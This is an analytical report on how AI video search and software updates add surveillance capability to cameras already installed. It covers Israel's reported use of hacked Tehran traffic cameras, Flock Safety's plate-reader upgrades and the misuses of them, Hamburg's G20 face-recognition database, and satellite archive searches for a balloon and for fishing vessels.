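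Iran nevertheless installed more cameras during the protests of December 2025. A regional official told the Financial Times that Israel hacked the new feeds in real time and used them to identify members of the Basij, a paramilitary force the regime uses against protesters.

The Financial Times published the fullest account of the strike in early March, which The Irish Times also ran as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and had been sending their images to servers in Israel. One camera near the leadership compound on Pasteur Street showed where the guards parked their private cars. Algorithms added each guard's address, duty hours, route to work and the person they usually protected, to build what intelligence officers call a pattern of life, a person's routine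 reconstructed from many separate sightings. On the morning of the strike, cameras and phone networks indicated that senior officials were on their way to the compound. Israeli jets then fired as many as 30 munitions at it.

Language search first appeared in the reporting in June, when a second Financial Times report, also published in The Irish Times, said recent advances in AI video analysis had helped Israel find patterns in the guards' behavior and pick out targets from millions of hours of footage.

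### How much did better models contribute?

The Financial Times and the Associated Press, which first described the hacked cameras, may not have independent sources. The AP had two anonymous sources of its own, but one gave nearly the same details as the Financial Times' sources, including the parked cars, and could be one of the same people.

Few people have spoken under their own names, and most of them talk about AI in general. The most direct is Raz Zimmt, who directs Iran research at an Israeli institute and once served in Unit 8200. Zimmt told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI let Israel use data that "was always available but was previously impossible to process". This closely matches the idea of latent capability, but Zimmt is a former insider and did not say which data or which tool. Amit Assa, formerly of Israel's domestic security service, told the Associated Press that cameras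 matter because commanders can see a person's face on a screen before they decide to strike. That requires a live picture and someone who knows the face, and AI adds little.

Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's FSB security service, said on May 26 that Israel and the United States had located the Iranian officials partly through "backdoors" in Tehran's video systems. His explanation did not mention AI.

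Vendors make the boldest claims. Rotem Abeles, a co-founder of the surveillance company Airis, told the Financial Times that within the past year AI had "shortened the time to do this sort of work from days to minutes". If "days" means two working days and "minutes" means ten, the work is now about a hundred times faster. But Abeles gave no error rate, and the estimate should include the time a person spends checking the results, because Mustafa and Husain found that models sometimes report events that never happened. Matan Goldner, chief executive of Conntour, said the new capability is finding the exact moment one wants across thousands of feeds. Conntour's customers include Israeli intelligence, but the Financial Times did not report that Israel used either company's product in Tehran. According to CTech, Conntour was founded in 2024 and Airis has raised $60 million, so both have reason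 to impress investors as well as customers.

The tasks are better evidence than the testimonials, because some of them did not need a new model. Watching the camera on the guards' parking spaces around the clock takes about four full-time employees, which any intelligence service can afford. Following a guard's car home across the city is too much work for people, but plate recognition and re-identification could do most of it, and both are older than language search. Israel also used social network analysis, a mathematical method that finds the important people in a group from the pattern of their contacts and doesn't need a vision-language model either.

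Answering an open question about the whole archive requires going through all of the video. At 2,000 working hours a year, 500 people would need a year to watch one million hours. At the ten cents per hour that Stanley estimated for early 2025, a model could search the same video for about $100,000 per question. If Israeli officers searched millions of hours for behavior they could not specify in advance, AI was the only practical way to do it. The June report implies that they ran such searches, but it gives no example from the hunt for Khamenei.

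The timing also suggests that the newest models were not decisive. People familiar with the technology told the Financial Times that AI's ability to interpret images improved sharply around 2023 and again in about mid-2025. But Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had monitored the near-weekly gatherings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the year before the strike. Someone had proposed bombing the group before the June 2025 war, but planners gave priority to Iran's nuclear program. So Israel could apparently already find the group at about the time of the mid-2025 improvement, though the 2023 improvement may have helped.

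The CIA also had a human source, which the people who described the operation to The Irish Times called "even more concrete" than the cameras and phones. Accounts conflict over who learned the time of the meeting. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the CIA found out and told Israel, and that the two countries then postponed an attack planned for Friday night. Israeli officials say Israel learned that the meeting had moved from Saturday evening to Saturday morning. If the CIA version is right, the cameras mainly confirmed what a person had already reported. Confirmation was still valuable, because Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to establish with high certainty that a target is where they think it is.

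Khamenei also made the killing easier. A person interviewed by the Financial Times said he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached, and usually sheltered in one during wartime. More than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials told the newspaper that the killing was a political decision and not simply a technological achievement.

On this evidence, killing Khamenei probably did not require better models. Years of access, an informant, phone data and older software might well have been enough. Some doubt remains because the AI platform is classified. The officials who praise it also have a motive to credit it, since a spy agency that still has informants in Tehran would want Iran to suspect its cameras rather than its staff.

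The number of targets is stronger evidence that the models mattered. The Israeli military counted more than 250 other senior officials killed in the first month of the war, too many for a method that takes weeks of watching per person. Tracking one person used to require laborious visual confirmation, but Israel has automated this in recent years, the Financial Times reported. In March, Israel also identified Basij checkpoints even though many members had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets, according to a person familiar with the operation. It combined footage from dashboard cameras, traffic cameras and drones with car registrations.

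The count also reflects the collapse of Iran's air defenses and constant patrols by Israeli drones, not just software. Israel also had failures. Early in March it bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to be choosing Khamenei's successor, but they had met online. An Israeli official later said the aim was only to stop the meeting. Israel's best systems had also failed for a year to find the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in Gaza.

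### Iran inside Israel's cameras

Iran is the closest thing to a control case. Like Israel, it had hacked the other side's cameras, but it reportedly got limited use from them because it could not process the footage.

Iran hacked cameras in Jerusalem during the June 2025 war to see missile damage that Israeli censors kept off the air. Yossi Karadi, who heads Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said Iranian operatives had hacked a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before a missile hit the institute. He also said Iran had used parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. The security company Check Point Research concluded that Iran uses hacked cameras to support missile operations and assess the results.

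Except for tracking prominent people, these are questions about a known place at a known time, which one person looking at one screen can answer. Iran reportedly could not do searches where nobody knows in advance which camera or hour matters.

But the two countries differed in more than software. Israel had years of access to nearly all of one city's traffic cameras, in one collection. Hackers entered just over 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, according to *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) from NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site. With so few cameras, even an excellent model could seldom follow a car from one to the next. Israel also had informants close to Iran's leadership and aircraft over Tehran. The comparison is therefore consistent with models mattering, but it doesn't show how much they matter.

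Closing Iran's gap in video search would not be expensive either. In Cavasin and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL processed video in about 15% of its playing time. At that speed, 38 machines could keep up with 250 cameras, although that small model missed most of what it was looking for. *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (The National, October 2026) reported that Khamenei's son and successor was pushing for more AI in the country's security. If Iran gets good video search, every Israeli camera it can still reach will become more useful to it, even if Israel installs nothing new.

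### When the outsider gets more than the owner

The five things that turn a latent capability into a real one can belong to different parties. In Tehran, Iran paid for the coverage, while Israel brought the software and the aircraft and made its own copy of the pictures. If Iran had shortened its retention period to a day, that would not have removed anything from the servers in Tel Aviv, and Israel could search whatever it kept there again each time its models improved.

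Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains that some cameras now send out numerical descriptions of faces along with the video. An intruder in a system built to identify dissidents could therefore receive some of the owner's analysis as well as the footage. Whether this happened in Iran is unknown.

Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM told the Associated Press that the systems authoritarian states build to secure their rule may make their leaders most visible to their enemies. The effect is probably strongest in states like Iran and Russia, because a government that gathers a whole city's cameras into one network also creates a single target worth hacking. Scattered American shop cameras are less attractive to a foreign intelligence service, and inconvenient for detectives, because they are not connected in one network.

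Governments reacted quickly. Russia's security services shut down parts of the special camera system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people told the Financial Times. The services turned those parts back on only after engineers had tried to seal the system off from the internet. This system is separate from Moscow's city cameras.

India set April 1, 2026 as a hard deadline for banning Chinese cameras. The Financial Times noted that this came a month after news of the Tehran hack. A month is very little time to prepare such a ban, so the policy was probably already under way, and the timing alone does not show that the hack caused it.

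Gulf officials had long protected oil facilities but had not thought of street cameras as weapons, according to Muhanad Seloom of the Doha Institute for Graduate Studies, who told the Associated Press that "there is alarm all over". Gulf monarchies barred residents from filming Iranian strikes, and the United Arab Emirates arrested dozens of people for sharing videos. Seloom thinks the governments were protecting their reputations but also feared that Iran's military would use the footage. If so, they were treating residents' phones as a sensor network that an enemy could search.

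Israel, which had gained the most from other people's cameras, also had to warn its own public about hacking. The cyber directorate said in March that it had alerted hundreds of camera owners whom Iran had targeted, and Karadi said it had blocked 50 hacking attempts. The Jerusalem Post reported another case, in which a poultry farmer in northern Israel contacted the directorate after the language settings of a chicken-coop camera changed to Arabic. The directorate found that hackers had accessed the camera, which also showed Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border, and helped the farmer secure it and change its viewing angle.

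Most of these measures are meant to keep intruders out, and only the farmer's new camera angle reduces what an intruder would see. One Ukrainian hacker told the Financial Times that cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin, are still "regularly hacked", but would not say whether Ukraine can analyze the footage at scale.

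## What did American license plate readers gain after they were installed?

The evidence on Tehran comes mostly from anonymous officials. License plate readers in American towns are better documented, because police departments lease them under public contracts, the vendor advertises each new function, and the system logs searches. These records make it possible to check whether installed cameras gained each function through software alone or needed new equipment.

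Garrett Langley founded Flock Safety, the largest vendor, in 2017, and its first customers were homeowners' associations. About 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 police agencies are now customers, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. Vice reported that plate readers had traditionally been expensive police equipment and that Flock offered a much cheaper one for $2,500. An order form from Flock Safety (2021) lists five cameras at that price for the small city of Pasadena Hills, Missouri, for a first-year total of $12,500 plus $1,250 in fees.

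Jon Polly, a security consultant, told Security Management that Flock's license plate readers use fairly ordinary surveillance cameras, which depend heavily on light and weather and struggle with fast traffic. CEHRP (2022) took an older Flock camera apart and found that a motion detector triggers it, so it would probably photograph pedestrians and cyclists too. These cameras may be worse than specialized ones at reading plates on a highway, but a picture of the whole scene gives later software more to analyze.

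### The functions in order

Flock Safety (2020) added nationwide search to its license plate readers without new equipment when it launched TALON on August 19, 2020. At the time, more than 400 police agencies used its cameras. Departments could choose to share their records with others in their state or across the country at no extra cost. *Partners in Surveillance*, an article about TALON, reports that users could already search by a vehicle's model, color, and features like spoilers or roof racks.

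In February 2025, Flock Safety (2025) introduced FreeForm, which lets officers search all of its plate readers and video cameras using plain-language descriptions such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe". FreeForm was at first a paid test program, according to Flock Safety's *Introducing FreeForm*, so departments had to opt in, but the installed cameras needed no physical work.

In June, Flock Safety (2025) told police that every existing plate reader could soon provide video through a free, optional update sent over the cloud. "Flock customers don't have to do a thing or pay a thing," said its chief strategy officer, Bailey Quintrell. The company also offered a new camera that can turn and zoom and, for departments that wanted a wider view, a separate video camera for $500 more per year plus installation. FreeForm could now also search other departments' shared cameras and find people by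 description, though only in video feeds, not plate-reader feeds.

Flock also added two tools that use the stored data. Nova, launched alongside FreeForm, searches plate reads together with dispatch, jail and other police records. *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance* (Stanley, August 2025) reported that Flock had begun selling a second tool, which scans the movements of all vehicles in its database and alerts police to suspicious patterns. It also reported that Flock was planning to connect its system to commercial data brokers, so that police could "jump from LPR [license plate reader] to person".

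| Function | Date | Did cameras already installed get it through software? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide search | August 2020 | Yes, free, if the department opted in | Flock Safety |
| Search by model, color or roof rack | Early 2020s | Software feature, perhaps there from the start | *Partners in Surveillance* |
| Language search for vehicles | February 2025 | Yes, for a fee at first | Flock Safety |
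| Joint search with other police records | February 2025 | Yes, it works on stored data | Flock Safety |
| Language search for people | June 2025 | Only video cameras, including some from other makers | Flock Safety |
| Video from plate readers | Announced June 2025 | Yes, free | Flock Safety |
| Wider or zooming video | June 2025 | No, it takes a new camera | Flock Safety |
| Movement-pattern alerts | By August 2025 | Yes, they run on the central database | Stanley |
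| Lookup of people through data brokers | Planned, August 2025 | Yes, it works on stored data | Stanley |

Flock has a sales motive for describing upgrades as effortless, and its announcements don't prove that the upgrades were delivered. Some outside evidence comes from a Flock camera that hackers took down in September 2026. They copied its contents, including 27,321 video clips and 1.6 million images, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported that the files also revealed how the cameras track both vehicles and people. If plate readers already record people, the rule that FreeForm cannot search for people in their feeds is probably a product decision that Flock could reverse with another update.

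FreeForm's extension to other makers' cameras comes closest to a pure sensor overhang. It works with video systems from companies such as Genetec and Milestone, so a city can get language search on cameras it bought years earlier from another company.

### How much of the gain came from better AI?

Most of the functions arrived as software, but only some depended on a better model. Nationwide search changed who could access the data, video changed what the devices recorded, and the links to police records and data brokers joined databases. Language search clearly needed recent AI, and the movement-pattern alerts may have needed some.

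*Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (Marlow, 2026) gives AI a larger role. Testifying for the ACLU, Marlow said Flock collects more than 20 billion scans a month, about 57 for every American, and that no number of human reviewers could get through them all until AI made it easy. This is true for an officer who wants the software to suggest suspects, but less so for one who already has a plate number, because an ordinary database can find one plate among 20 billion records without AI. That search produces a list of where the car has been, which already shows most of the driver's pattern of life.

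Marlow's second cause is venture capital, which paid for many more cameras. Monthly scans have grown about fortyfold since TALON's early days, when it collected up to 500 million a month. Software alone cannot explain that growth, because thousands of towns and businesses also leased cameras. Each new camera made nationwide search more powerful for everyone connected to the network. A town that added no cameras after 2020 still gained access to a much larger network, and its residents became visible to many more agencies.

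### Who decided?

Clause 2.4 of Flock Safety's standard contract is headed "Updates to Platform". In the company's contract with Everett, Washington, it lets Flock make any update it "deems necessary or useful", including updates to maintain its competitive strength. The same clause appears in a contract between Flock Safety (2025) and Collin County, Texas, where it also provides that updates will not materially change the terms of the agreement. That provision does not limit what the cameras can do. City of Everett's *Flock Group Inc. 6/7/2024* (2024) records that the council approved the $225,000 deal on May 29, 2024. Flock launched FreeForm and Nova during that contract, and clause 2.4 did not require it to ask the council first.

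Councils do vote when equipment changes. In Addison, Texas, the council authorized a pilot in 2018, an expansion in 2021 and a switch to Flock's hardware in 2025, according to the Addison Police Department's *Flock Safety FAQs*. In March 2026 Berkeley's council had separate items before it on fixed cameras, private camera feeds and drones, all of which would run on Flock's platform alongside the city's plate readers. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board wrote in its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) that it knew of no assessment of the combined system, which would let an operator identify a car, pull up nearby video and send a drone after it from one screen. The board asked for an amendment to clause 2.4 requiring the city's written consent before Flock changed any feature affecting access to data.

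Mountain View, California, learned only later that outside agencies had accessed its license plate data without its approval. The city's policy prohibited sharing data out of state and required the police chief or a designee to approve each agency. The first camera went live in August 2024. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that Flock turned on a nationwide setting for that camera without the police department's permission or knowledge, and that federal agencies, including offices of the firearms bureau ATF and two Air Force bases, accessed its data until November. Flock did not keep records for those months, so it cannot tell whether the searches returned any license plate information. A statewide setting had also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies the police had not approved. According to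 the Berkeley board, this led to about 600,000 searches by more than 250 agencies in over a year.

Mountain View's police chief shut down the city's license plate cameras on February 2, 2026, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract. The mayor told KTVU that council members had feared looking like Luddites when they approved the cameras. "I regret that I could not say what my actual concerns were," the mayor said (*2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*).

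Officials outside Mountain View also learned late how their systems were being used. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management about a chief who did not know that the department had opted in to nationwide search, and warned that consent on paper "is not the same as a decision in fact". In Pflugerville, Texas, more than 400 agencies had accessed the city's system but only 83 were authorized, according to the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*. The Berkeley board reports that in Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered it to shut down, and a resident noticed before the police did.

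Flock also changed its standard terms while its cameras were in place. Stanley lists four changes in the seven months up to February 16, 2026. Flock removed a sentence promising that it would not sell customer data. It gave itself the exclusive right to decide how and when customers get access to that data, and a perpetual right to use the data to "support and improve" its services. It also reduced its liability and made contracts harder to leave. The perpetual right could matter most in the future, because a city's data may still help improve the software for other customers after the city cancels.

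Flock Safety says in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update* (2026) that customers still own and control their data and that the changes only simplify the language. In *The Deal has been Altered Further*, the critic van Pelt (2026) objects that the terms are now on a website Flock can change at will. According to Flock Safety's *Building on Trust*, online terms apply only to customers whose agreements refer to them, so a city that signed a standalone contract keeps the old wording.

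### What police used it for

Police departments usually justify plate readers as tools against car theft and violent crime. The search logs, which include a field for the officer's reason, show other uses. Stanley writes that 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained records of nationwide searches and found many that local officers had run for the immigration agency ICE. Denver's logs contain more than 1,400 such searches since June 2024, according to the ACLU. In August 2025 an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Search logs also showed that a Texas officer had searched nationwide for a woman who had a self-administered abortion, which is illegal in Texas.

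The best-counted misuse is by officers who track people they know. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of unauthorized use, many of whom had followed relatives or current or former partners. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (Institute for Justice, 2026) describes an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly searched for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times, and a sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, who faces charges over more than 6,000 searches. The institute has an interest in the subject because it is suing two cities over plate readers, including Norfolk, Virginia, but it gives a date and place for each case. It notes that victims reported most of the cases, journalists found several by reading public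 search logs, and internal investigations first uncovered only a few.

Nearly all of these searches used plate lookup, the oldest function in the system. A better AI model adds nothing for an officer who already knows the target's plate. The new functions also let officers search for people whose plate or name they don't know. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to look for people, with descriptions like "person on skateboard", and that some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. That is few compared with the misuses of plate lookup, but FreeForm's people search is also much newer.

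Errors also cause harm. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, told a Senate hearing about being wrongly accused of causing a fatal crash, based on an image of Isaacs's car taken far from the scene. Flock says that police flag only nine in a million of its alerts as inaccurate. Security Management could not verify that figure, which would leave out mistakes like this one, where the camera may have read the plate correctly and the investigators drew the wrong conclusion.

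### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Police forces are convinced that license plate readers help solve crimes. Even Mountain View, when it announced the breach, called its cameras valuable and said they had helped in burglary cases and a reported kidnapping. Rankin and Lauer write that officers used Flock to search for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. In 2020, police in Pell City, Alabama, arrested a man suspected of shooting a deputy 170 miles away in Georgia, and Flock gave TALON part of the credit.

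The statistics are weaker evidence than the anecdotes. Flock's February 2025 announcement credits its readers with helping police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Cobb County, Georgia, reach 100% homicide solve rates. The announcement doesn't compare those rates with earlier ones or with rates in similar places that had no cameras. Police departments also normally count a solved homicide in the year they solve it, so old cases can raise the rate. A sales proposal from Flock Safety (2023) advertises a 60% reduction in local crime, a figure from a 2019 study by the Cobb County police, who were Flock customers.

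There is little independent evidence on how many more crimes police clear with Flock. The criminologist Ian Adams was still working on a Flock-related study in August 2026. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that Oakland's 293 readers made 638 million reads in 2025, and that barely any of them flagged a crime. That shows how low the base rate is, but it is a poor measure of usefulness because detectives mostly search the records after a crime instead of waiting for an alert. A fair test would compare clearance rates in similar towns with and without the cameras, and FreeForm would need a separate test.

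### The backlash

More than 80 communities have rejected Flock or backed out of contracts, by Security Management's count. That is equivalent to about 1% of Flock's 7,000 police customers, and some of those communities never had the cameras. The ACLU's list of such communities has at least 20 entries for August 2026 alone, including St. Paul, Minnesota, and Wilmington, Delaware. TechRadar's *Hackers just extracted a scary amount of data* reported that Boston followed in September over data sharing. San Diego, by contrast, signed a contract for new Flock software.

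On August 13, 2026, Flock announced several new controls along with its shorter default retention period. The controls include requirements that police enter a case code before each search and use an audit tool that locks out users who behave abnormally. Cities can also choose the offenses for which outside agencies may search their data, which lets them block immigration searches. The audit tool can work, since police in Savannah, Georgia, found misuse through the voluntary version and fired six employees. Robert Frommer, an Institute for Justice lawyer, called the changes "window dressing" because officers still decide whom to search for. None of the changes requires Flock to get a city's consent before adding another function.

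A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the matter on September 23. Langley and the heads of other surveillance firms declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). The chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, who had opened an investigation into Flock in August, said the new challenge was that billions of images can be searched, including with AI. Hawley also criticized the vendors for leaving police agencies to oversee themselves, Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*. The senior Democrat, Richard Durbin, wanted Congress to balance privacy and security.

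House members have introduced at least four bills. One would ban federal agencies from buying or operating systems that track people by plate or face. Another would deny federal money for the cameras, with exceptions for tolls and border security, and a third would require a warrant for federal use of local Flock data. The fourth, from Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, would tie some transportation funds to state bans on plate readers for anything except tolls, stolen vehicles and missing persons. His bill would also cover functions that Flock has not yet developed, because it limits the purpose of a search.

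## What has been found in recordings made before the tools existed?

When Flock adds a function that works on stored license plate reads, the function covers about the past week by default. Other owners keep recordings for years, so a new tool can search events from long before it existed. This is called retrospective analysis. Police in Hamburg, a software company working with Planet, and a group of ocean researchers have all tried it on very large archives.

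### Hamburg after the G20 riots

In July 2017, some of the protests at the G20 summit in Hamburg turned into severe riots. The police set up a special commission called "Schwarzer Block" (black bloc) to find the offenders. In *G20*, Schneider and Özdemir (2018), two members of the city parliament, asked the Senate, Hamburg's government, what recordings the commission held. In August 2018 the commission had more than 100 terabytes, about 94 of them from public transport. The fullest account of what the police did with this material is *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (HmbBfDI, 2018), an order from the city's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar.

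| Source of the recordings | Amount | Searched with face recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Underground stations | 83.6 TB | No |
| Suburban railway stations | 8.8 TB | Yes, eight stations |
| Police filming | 4.1 TB | Yes, at least part |
| Buses | 1.1 TB | No |
| Central station | 0.5 TB | No |
| Television and press | 0.4 TB | Yes, at least part |
| Private people and companies | 0.1 TB, plus 6,475 files from an upload portal | Yes, at least the portal files |
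| Internet and social networks | 0.002 TB | Yes, at least part |

On November 23, 2017, the police began loading about 17 terabytes of videos and images into a face recognition program called Videmo 360. The program searched for faces in a collection that grew to 15,157 videos and 16,480 images. It turned each face it found into a template, a numerical description that serves the same purpose as an embedding, and stored it with the face's exact place in the recording. This took eight weeks. Nobody looked through the station footage first, so anyone who used one of the eight stations during the summit could end up in the database. There is no figure for how many people it contained.

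Searches started in March 2018. An investigator who saw someone commit an offence on video could, with a prosecutor's approval, compare that person's face with all the templates. After about ten minutes the program returned a list of possible matches. The investigator removed the wrong ones, added the right ones to the suspect's profile and searched again, usually until nothing new came up. A profile could grow to more than 2,000 images.

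City officials told a parliamentary committee that just watching all the video would have taken over 60 years. If they meant one person's working years, 60 people could have done it in about a year, which would be expensive but possible for a big police force. But the viewers would have had to remember every suspect's face while they watched, or start again for each new suspect.

By August 8, 2018, the commission had run 341 searches. The Senate told Schneider and Özdemir that 147 of them, or 43%, helped an investigation. The program identified only three people who had been unknown to the police, and HmbBfDI reports a fourth by November. The number of searches eventually reached 782.

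Four names is a poor result for so large a database, but recognizing faces was probably not the main obstacle. To name a stranger, the police need a picture of the same face with a name attached. The program had few of those, and it made some identifications only because officers had filmed people's identity papers during checks. The federal police have many more named photographs, but the commission's 95 requests to search them produced only two names. The program was more useful for suspects the police already knew, who accounted for 167 of the 341 searches. It could show where else they had been, what they did before and after an offence, and whether they had committed other offences.

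Nobody measured the errors. When asked for an error rate, the Senate replied that the system had none, because an officer always made the final decision. The reply did not include how many wrong faces the program suggested or how often an officer accepted one. Caspar objected that the program's preselection influences the officer who checks it. The program also often failed to find faces that were masked, tilted or turned away, so rioters who had covered their faces were harder to find than the commuters around them.

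The police never loaded the underground footage, which made up more than four-fifths of the archive. They said copying it from the external disks and analyzing it would take too long, and that the system's capacity was limited. Much of the archive's potential therefore remained unused even after the police bought the software, because they had the recordings, legal access and a model but couldn't process that much footage.

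Caspar told the police in July 2018 that the database was illegal, and on December 18 he ordered its deletion. He objected to the police making templates of thousands of people whom nobody suspected of anything, but left open whether they had obtained the recordings lawfully. He argued that a live system that compares passing faces with a wanted list can immediately delete everyone else's data, whereas a retrospective search needs a stored database of everyone. He wanted parliament to specify the offences, footage and period for which the police could do this, with a check such as a judge's approval. The police considered the program merely an aid for viewing evidence they already had.

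The city's administrative court, Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (2019), annulled the order on October 23, 2019. It held that Caspar had assessed what the police might do with the database instead of what they were doing. It also held that a general clause in the federal data protection act allowed the searches, and that a commissioner could not order a deletion on the grounds that the clause was too vague. The clause permits the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. The court thought the searches met this standard because people would have needed years to go through the same files.

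This last argument reverses the idea that people are protected when a search would take too much work. Before 2017, train passengers were safe from this kind of search because no one had the years it would take. The court treated that same lack of time as a reason the software was indispensable. By that logic, the larger an archive is, the easier it is to justify searching it automatically.

By May 28, 2020 the police had deleted the database, according to *Polizei Hamburg* (2020), an article on a German data security site. The police said the G20 cases no longer required it, Identity Week reported. Caspar, who had applied for permission to appeal, welcomed the deletion but had serious concerns about how the police had logged access to the data. He also pointed out that they could still use the method at the next big event. His order had noted that the police would keep the video and could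 recreate the database from it at any time.

### A balloon in Planet's archive

A Chinese balloon drifted across North America from January 28, 2023, until a fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. Corey Jaskolski, who runs the software company Synthetaic, wondered whether Planet's satellites had photographed it. Planet's *How we tracked the Chinese balloon in satellite data* includes his account of the search.

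Jaskolski had no satellite picture of the balloon to train a detector on. Planet's cameras capture red, green and blue a fraction of a second apart, so a moving object shows up as three colored spots. He drew something like a snowman in these three colors and gave it to Synthetaic's program, RAIC. The program groups pieces of imagery by how similar they are to the example, the user marks the right ones, and the program searches again. It found the balloon in images of South Carolina within two minutes. Jaskolski checked the result using the object's size and shape, social media reports and wind maps.

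He could now use a real picture as the example. Synthetaic followed the balloon back across the United States to a point north of Spokane, Washington, and lost it over Alaska. Until then, the team had narrowed each search with wind models, which calculate where a floating object must have come from. The calculated position becomes less certain as the time since the last sighting grows, and over the Pacific the gap was too long. The team therefore loaded seven days of images, about 60 terabytes, covering an area that included eastern China, the Koreas and much of Japan. They found the balloon in an image from January 20. From there, they could use wind models again, which led to four more sightings in the western Pacific. In the earliest, on January 15, the balloon was 25 kilometers off the Chinese island of Hainan.

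Jaskolski writes that the balloon was tracked to its original launch location. The images support a slightly weaker conclusion, that it was near Hainan on January 15. A plausible site on the island's east coast is 116 kilometers from that position, but Planet calls it only a possible launch site, and no image shows the launch.

The program found the balloon 12 times in the 21 days from January 15 to February 4, so it found nothing on at least nine of those days. Neither company has published how many wrong candidates the user had to reject. Loading the images took much longer than searching them. The search also relied heavily on people, who knew how the cameras distort a moving object, where witnesses had seen the balloon and which way the wind had blown. In *What can be achieved with satellite data and AI*, an interview with the Japanese space site Sorabatake, Synthetaic explained that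 the balloon sometimes appeared as one yellow and one green spot, and that without a person guiding the program the company would have missed it many times.

The images were also less sharp than the best available. Synthetaic told Sorabatake that having a picture of every place every day mattered most, because a sharper satellite photographs a smaller area. When images are later used for a search nobody planned, wide coverage can be more useful than detail.

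This archive was only a few weeks old, and the program already existed when the balloon flew. A later search went back to 2021. The BBC's *Panorama* passed Synthetaic reports of a similar balloon over Taiwan that September. Using a picture of the balloon shot down in 2023 as the example, RAIC found the earlier balloon in an image from September 27, about 57 kilometers northwest of Taiwan, Taiwan News reported. The two balloons matched in size and altitude.

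The head of Taiwan's weather bureau had photographed this balloon from the ground that morning, and people had posted about it, but the satellite picture went unnoticed for well over a year. That picture added an exact position and linked the sighting to the later one. The searchers still needed somebody to tell them roughly where and when to look. Synthetaic said in the summer of 2023 that it had not searched any images taken since February, so any newer balloons in them would have gone undiscovered.

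To fix this, the company proposes loading all of Planet's images every day, so that they are already indexed when someone has a question. Planet's Robert Simmon describes the archive's value as "the ability to answer questions no one knew to ask". That fairly describes what a complete index would offer, but the balloon searches came closer to answering a question that many people were already asking in February 2023.

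### Fishing vessels on old radar images

Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Anyone can buy or collect the signals, so researchers had used them to map fishing worldwide. But some countries don't require every vessel to have AIS, and crews can switch it off.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at the fishing tracker Global Fishing Watch, looked for the missing vessels in old satellite images in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*. They mainly used radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, from Sentinel-1, a pair of European satellites that together passed over most coastal waters about every six days. The researchers processed 753,030 radar images and some optical images, a total of 2 petabytes, or twenty times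 the size of the Hamburg archive. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean, where over 75% of industrial activity takes place.

They worked in four steps:

1. A standard rule finds bright spots on the water. It flags a pixel if its brightness is greater than *μ* + *nσ*, where *μ* is the average brightness of the sea around it, *σ* is how much that brightness varies, and *n* is a threshold. The researchers set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period.
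2. A neural network examines a small square around each spot, decides whether there is really an object there and estimates its length. It was right about the object in 97.5% of test cases. Its typical error in length was 22 meters, about one pixel.
3. A matching program compares the detections with 53 billion AIS positions and works out which broadcasting ship, if any, could have been at that spot when the satellite passed.
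4. A second kind of network decides whether the vessel is a fishing vessel. A boat of 25 meters fills only a pixel or two, so the network doesn't examine its shape. It uses the estimated length and 11 maps of the surrounding area, including water depth, distance to port, temperature and ship traffic. It was right in 90.5% of test cases.

The network design in the fourth step dates from 2022, so it is newer than the recordings, which cover 2017 to 2021. The first step is much older. No part of the program that found the American balloon was newer than the recordings it searched. Having an archive also let the researchers improve their method by trial and error. They ran the detection rule over all the Sentinel-1 images several times, adjusting the thresholds, whereas someone watching live would have had one attempt per pass.

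The radar images showed an average of about 63,300 vessels at any moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. In the images, 70% of fishing vessels were in Asia, although public data had suggested that Europe and Asia fish about equally.

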